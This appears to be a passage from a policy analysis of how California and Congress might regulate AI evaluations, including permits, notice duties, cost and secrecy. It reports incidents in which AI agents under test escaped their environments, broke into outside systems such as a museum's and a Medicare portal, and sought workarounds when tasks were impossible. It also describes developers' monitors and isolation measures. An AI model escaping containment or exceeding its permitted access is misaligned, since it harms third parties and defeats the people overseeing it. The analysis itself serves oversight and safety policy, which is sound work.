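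Congress could make it matter more whether evaluations count as deployment. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Roll Call (2026) reported that states could still regulate a model's use or deployment. A California rule on evaluations would be more likely to remain in force if they counted as deployment. State legislators might want to classify them that way for this reason alone, even if they wrote special duties for tests and dropped the transparency report.

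### What developers already do

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The company also searched recent internal evaluations for similar problems and found several faulty configurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in to outside systems. It moved its riskiest internal cyber evaluations into stronger isolation.

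Anthropic's conditions for outside evaluators go beyond limiting internet access. Under them, each prompt in the example would list the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network use. Anthropic wants these limits written as instructions, such as "do not access the internet", rather than as claims that there is no connection, because a model can discover that a claim is false.

Evaluators should also confirm that every task has a solution. If the museum had never published its attendance figures, the agent's task was impossible, and agents given impossible tasks often look for other ways to finish. Checking the task in February might have prevented the break-in in March. Before the main test, evaluators should run the model offline, under close supervision, and ask it to look for ways out of the environment and to stop and report if it finds one.

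OpenAI has expanded its monitoring of models that use tools during training and evaluation, according to Lehane. For Astra, it monitors complete runs, including the model's written reasoning, and requires an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. It is also developing a framework for reporting misbehaviour.

These measures already include much of what a testing plan and a supervision rule would require. But they don't give the museum a right to notice or compensation, and a company can relax them without asking anyone. They also vary by company. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web doubted that xAI, a rival developer, would ever slow down voluntarily. A legal minimum would matter most for companies that won't act voluntarily, and would require little change from those that already meet it.

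### Delay, cost and secrecy

OpenAI has said its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company said they took substantial engineering work and a meaningful amount of computing. An approval process would also add waiting time, and a month's wait would double the length of the four-week test.

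Accidents cause delays too. After its incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In late August, its largest planned run of this training was still on hold. These pauses weaken the assumption that only regulated tests face delays, but they don't prove that approval would save time overall, since most tests cause no accident. Regulators could remove most of the waiting by approving a programme once and requiring a new application only for a much more capable model or looser safeguards.

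Secrecy is a more serious problem for the testing plan. A document that explains how a developer isolates its agents, and what its monitors might miss, would be useful to a hacker. The developer should be able to file it confidentially and delay disclosing any software flaw until the software's owner has fixed it. But Arnold and Llerena also criticise state laws that restrict agencies from sharing what they learn about internal use. If a warning stays in one state's emergency office, other states and the federal government can't act on it. Letting agencies share the information confidentially would solve this without revealing it to hackers.

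The state would also need staff to read the plans. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcing SB 53 would depend on press stories, whistle-blowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A staged permit would require far more work from the state. Even at five minutes a transcript, one official would need about 21 working weeks to read all 10,000 runs. A regulator could instead check the set-up, try the stop mechanism and read a sample of transcripts, perhaps with help from the independent assessors that SB 813 provides for. If it lacks the staff even for this, a permit would mostly add delay, and notice duties with penalties would be a better use of a small budget.

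### Small evaluators and tests that move

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposed duties could become a "moat" protecting it from smaller competitors, because they would require staff, technology and committees that OpenAI already has. He also accepted that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI itself had told Newsom a year earlier that early-stage teams often couldn't absorb the costs of compliance.

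A university group could face the same difficulty if it had money for 100 runs but none for a lawyer, an insurance policy or somebody on duty at night. Lehane wants federal safety requirements to apply only to the few laboratories building the most capable systems, not to start-ups or researchers far from the frontier.

That exemption makes sense for duties on building models, but it is harder to defend for running them on other people's systems, because the museum suffers the same harm whoever is testing. AISI's test also showed that a small number of runs isn't a reliable sign of low risk. A fairer arrangement would put the insurance, the filing and most of the monitoring on the large developer that supplies the unreleased model. The university would still have to check its connections, keep to the agreed scope and report a break-in. If it wanted to test a freely downloadable model, with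 no developer involved, a shared public test environment would help it more than an exemption.

If a state rule depended on where the servers were, the developer in the example could avoid it by moving the runs elsewhere. California could instead apply the duties to developers that build their models or do business in the state, wherever they run the tests. A foreign developer with no business in California would still not be covered, and a court might limit the state's power to regulate tests run elsewhere.

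A developer that needs a permit for evaluations could also avoid the requirement by calling the same 10,000 runs training, since agents often learn by attempting tasks and receiving a score. OpenAI's proposal prevents this by covering both training and evaluation. A company could still describe the runs as ordinary research for its staff, which is what OpenAI's agent was doing when it broke into the Medicare portal. The duty to notify the museum should apply to that work as well.
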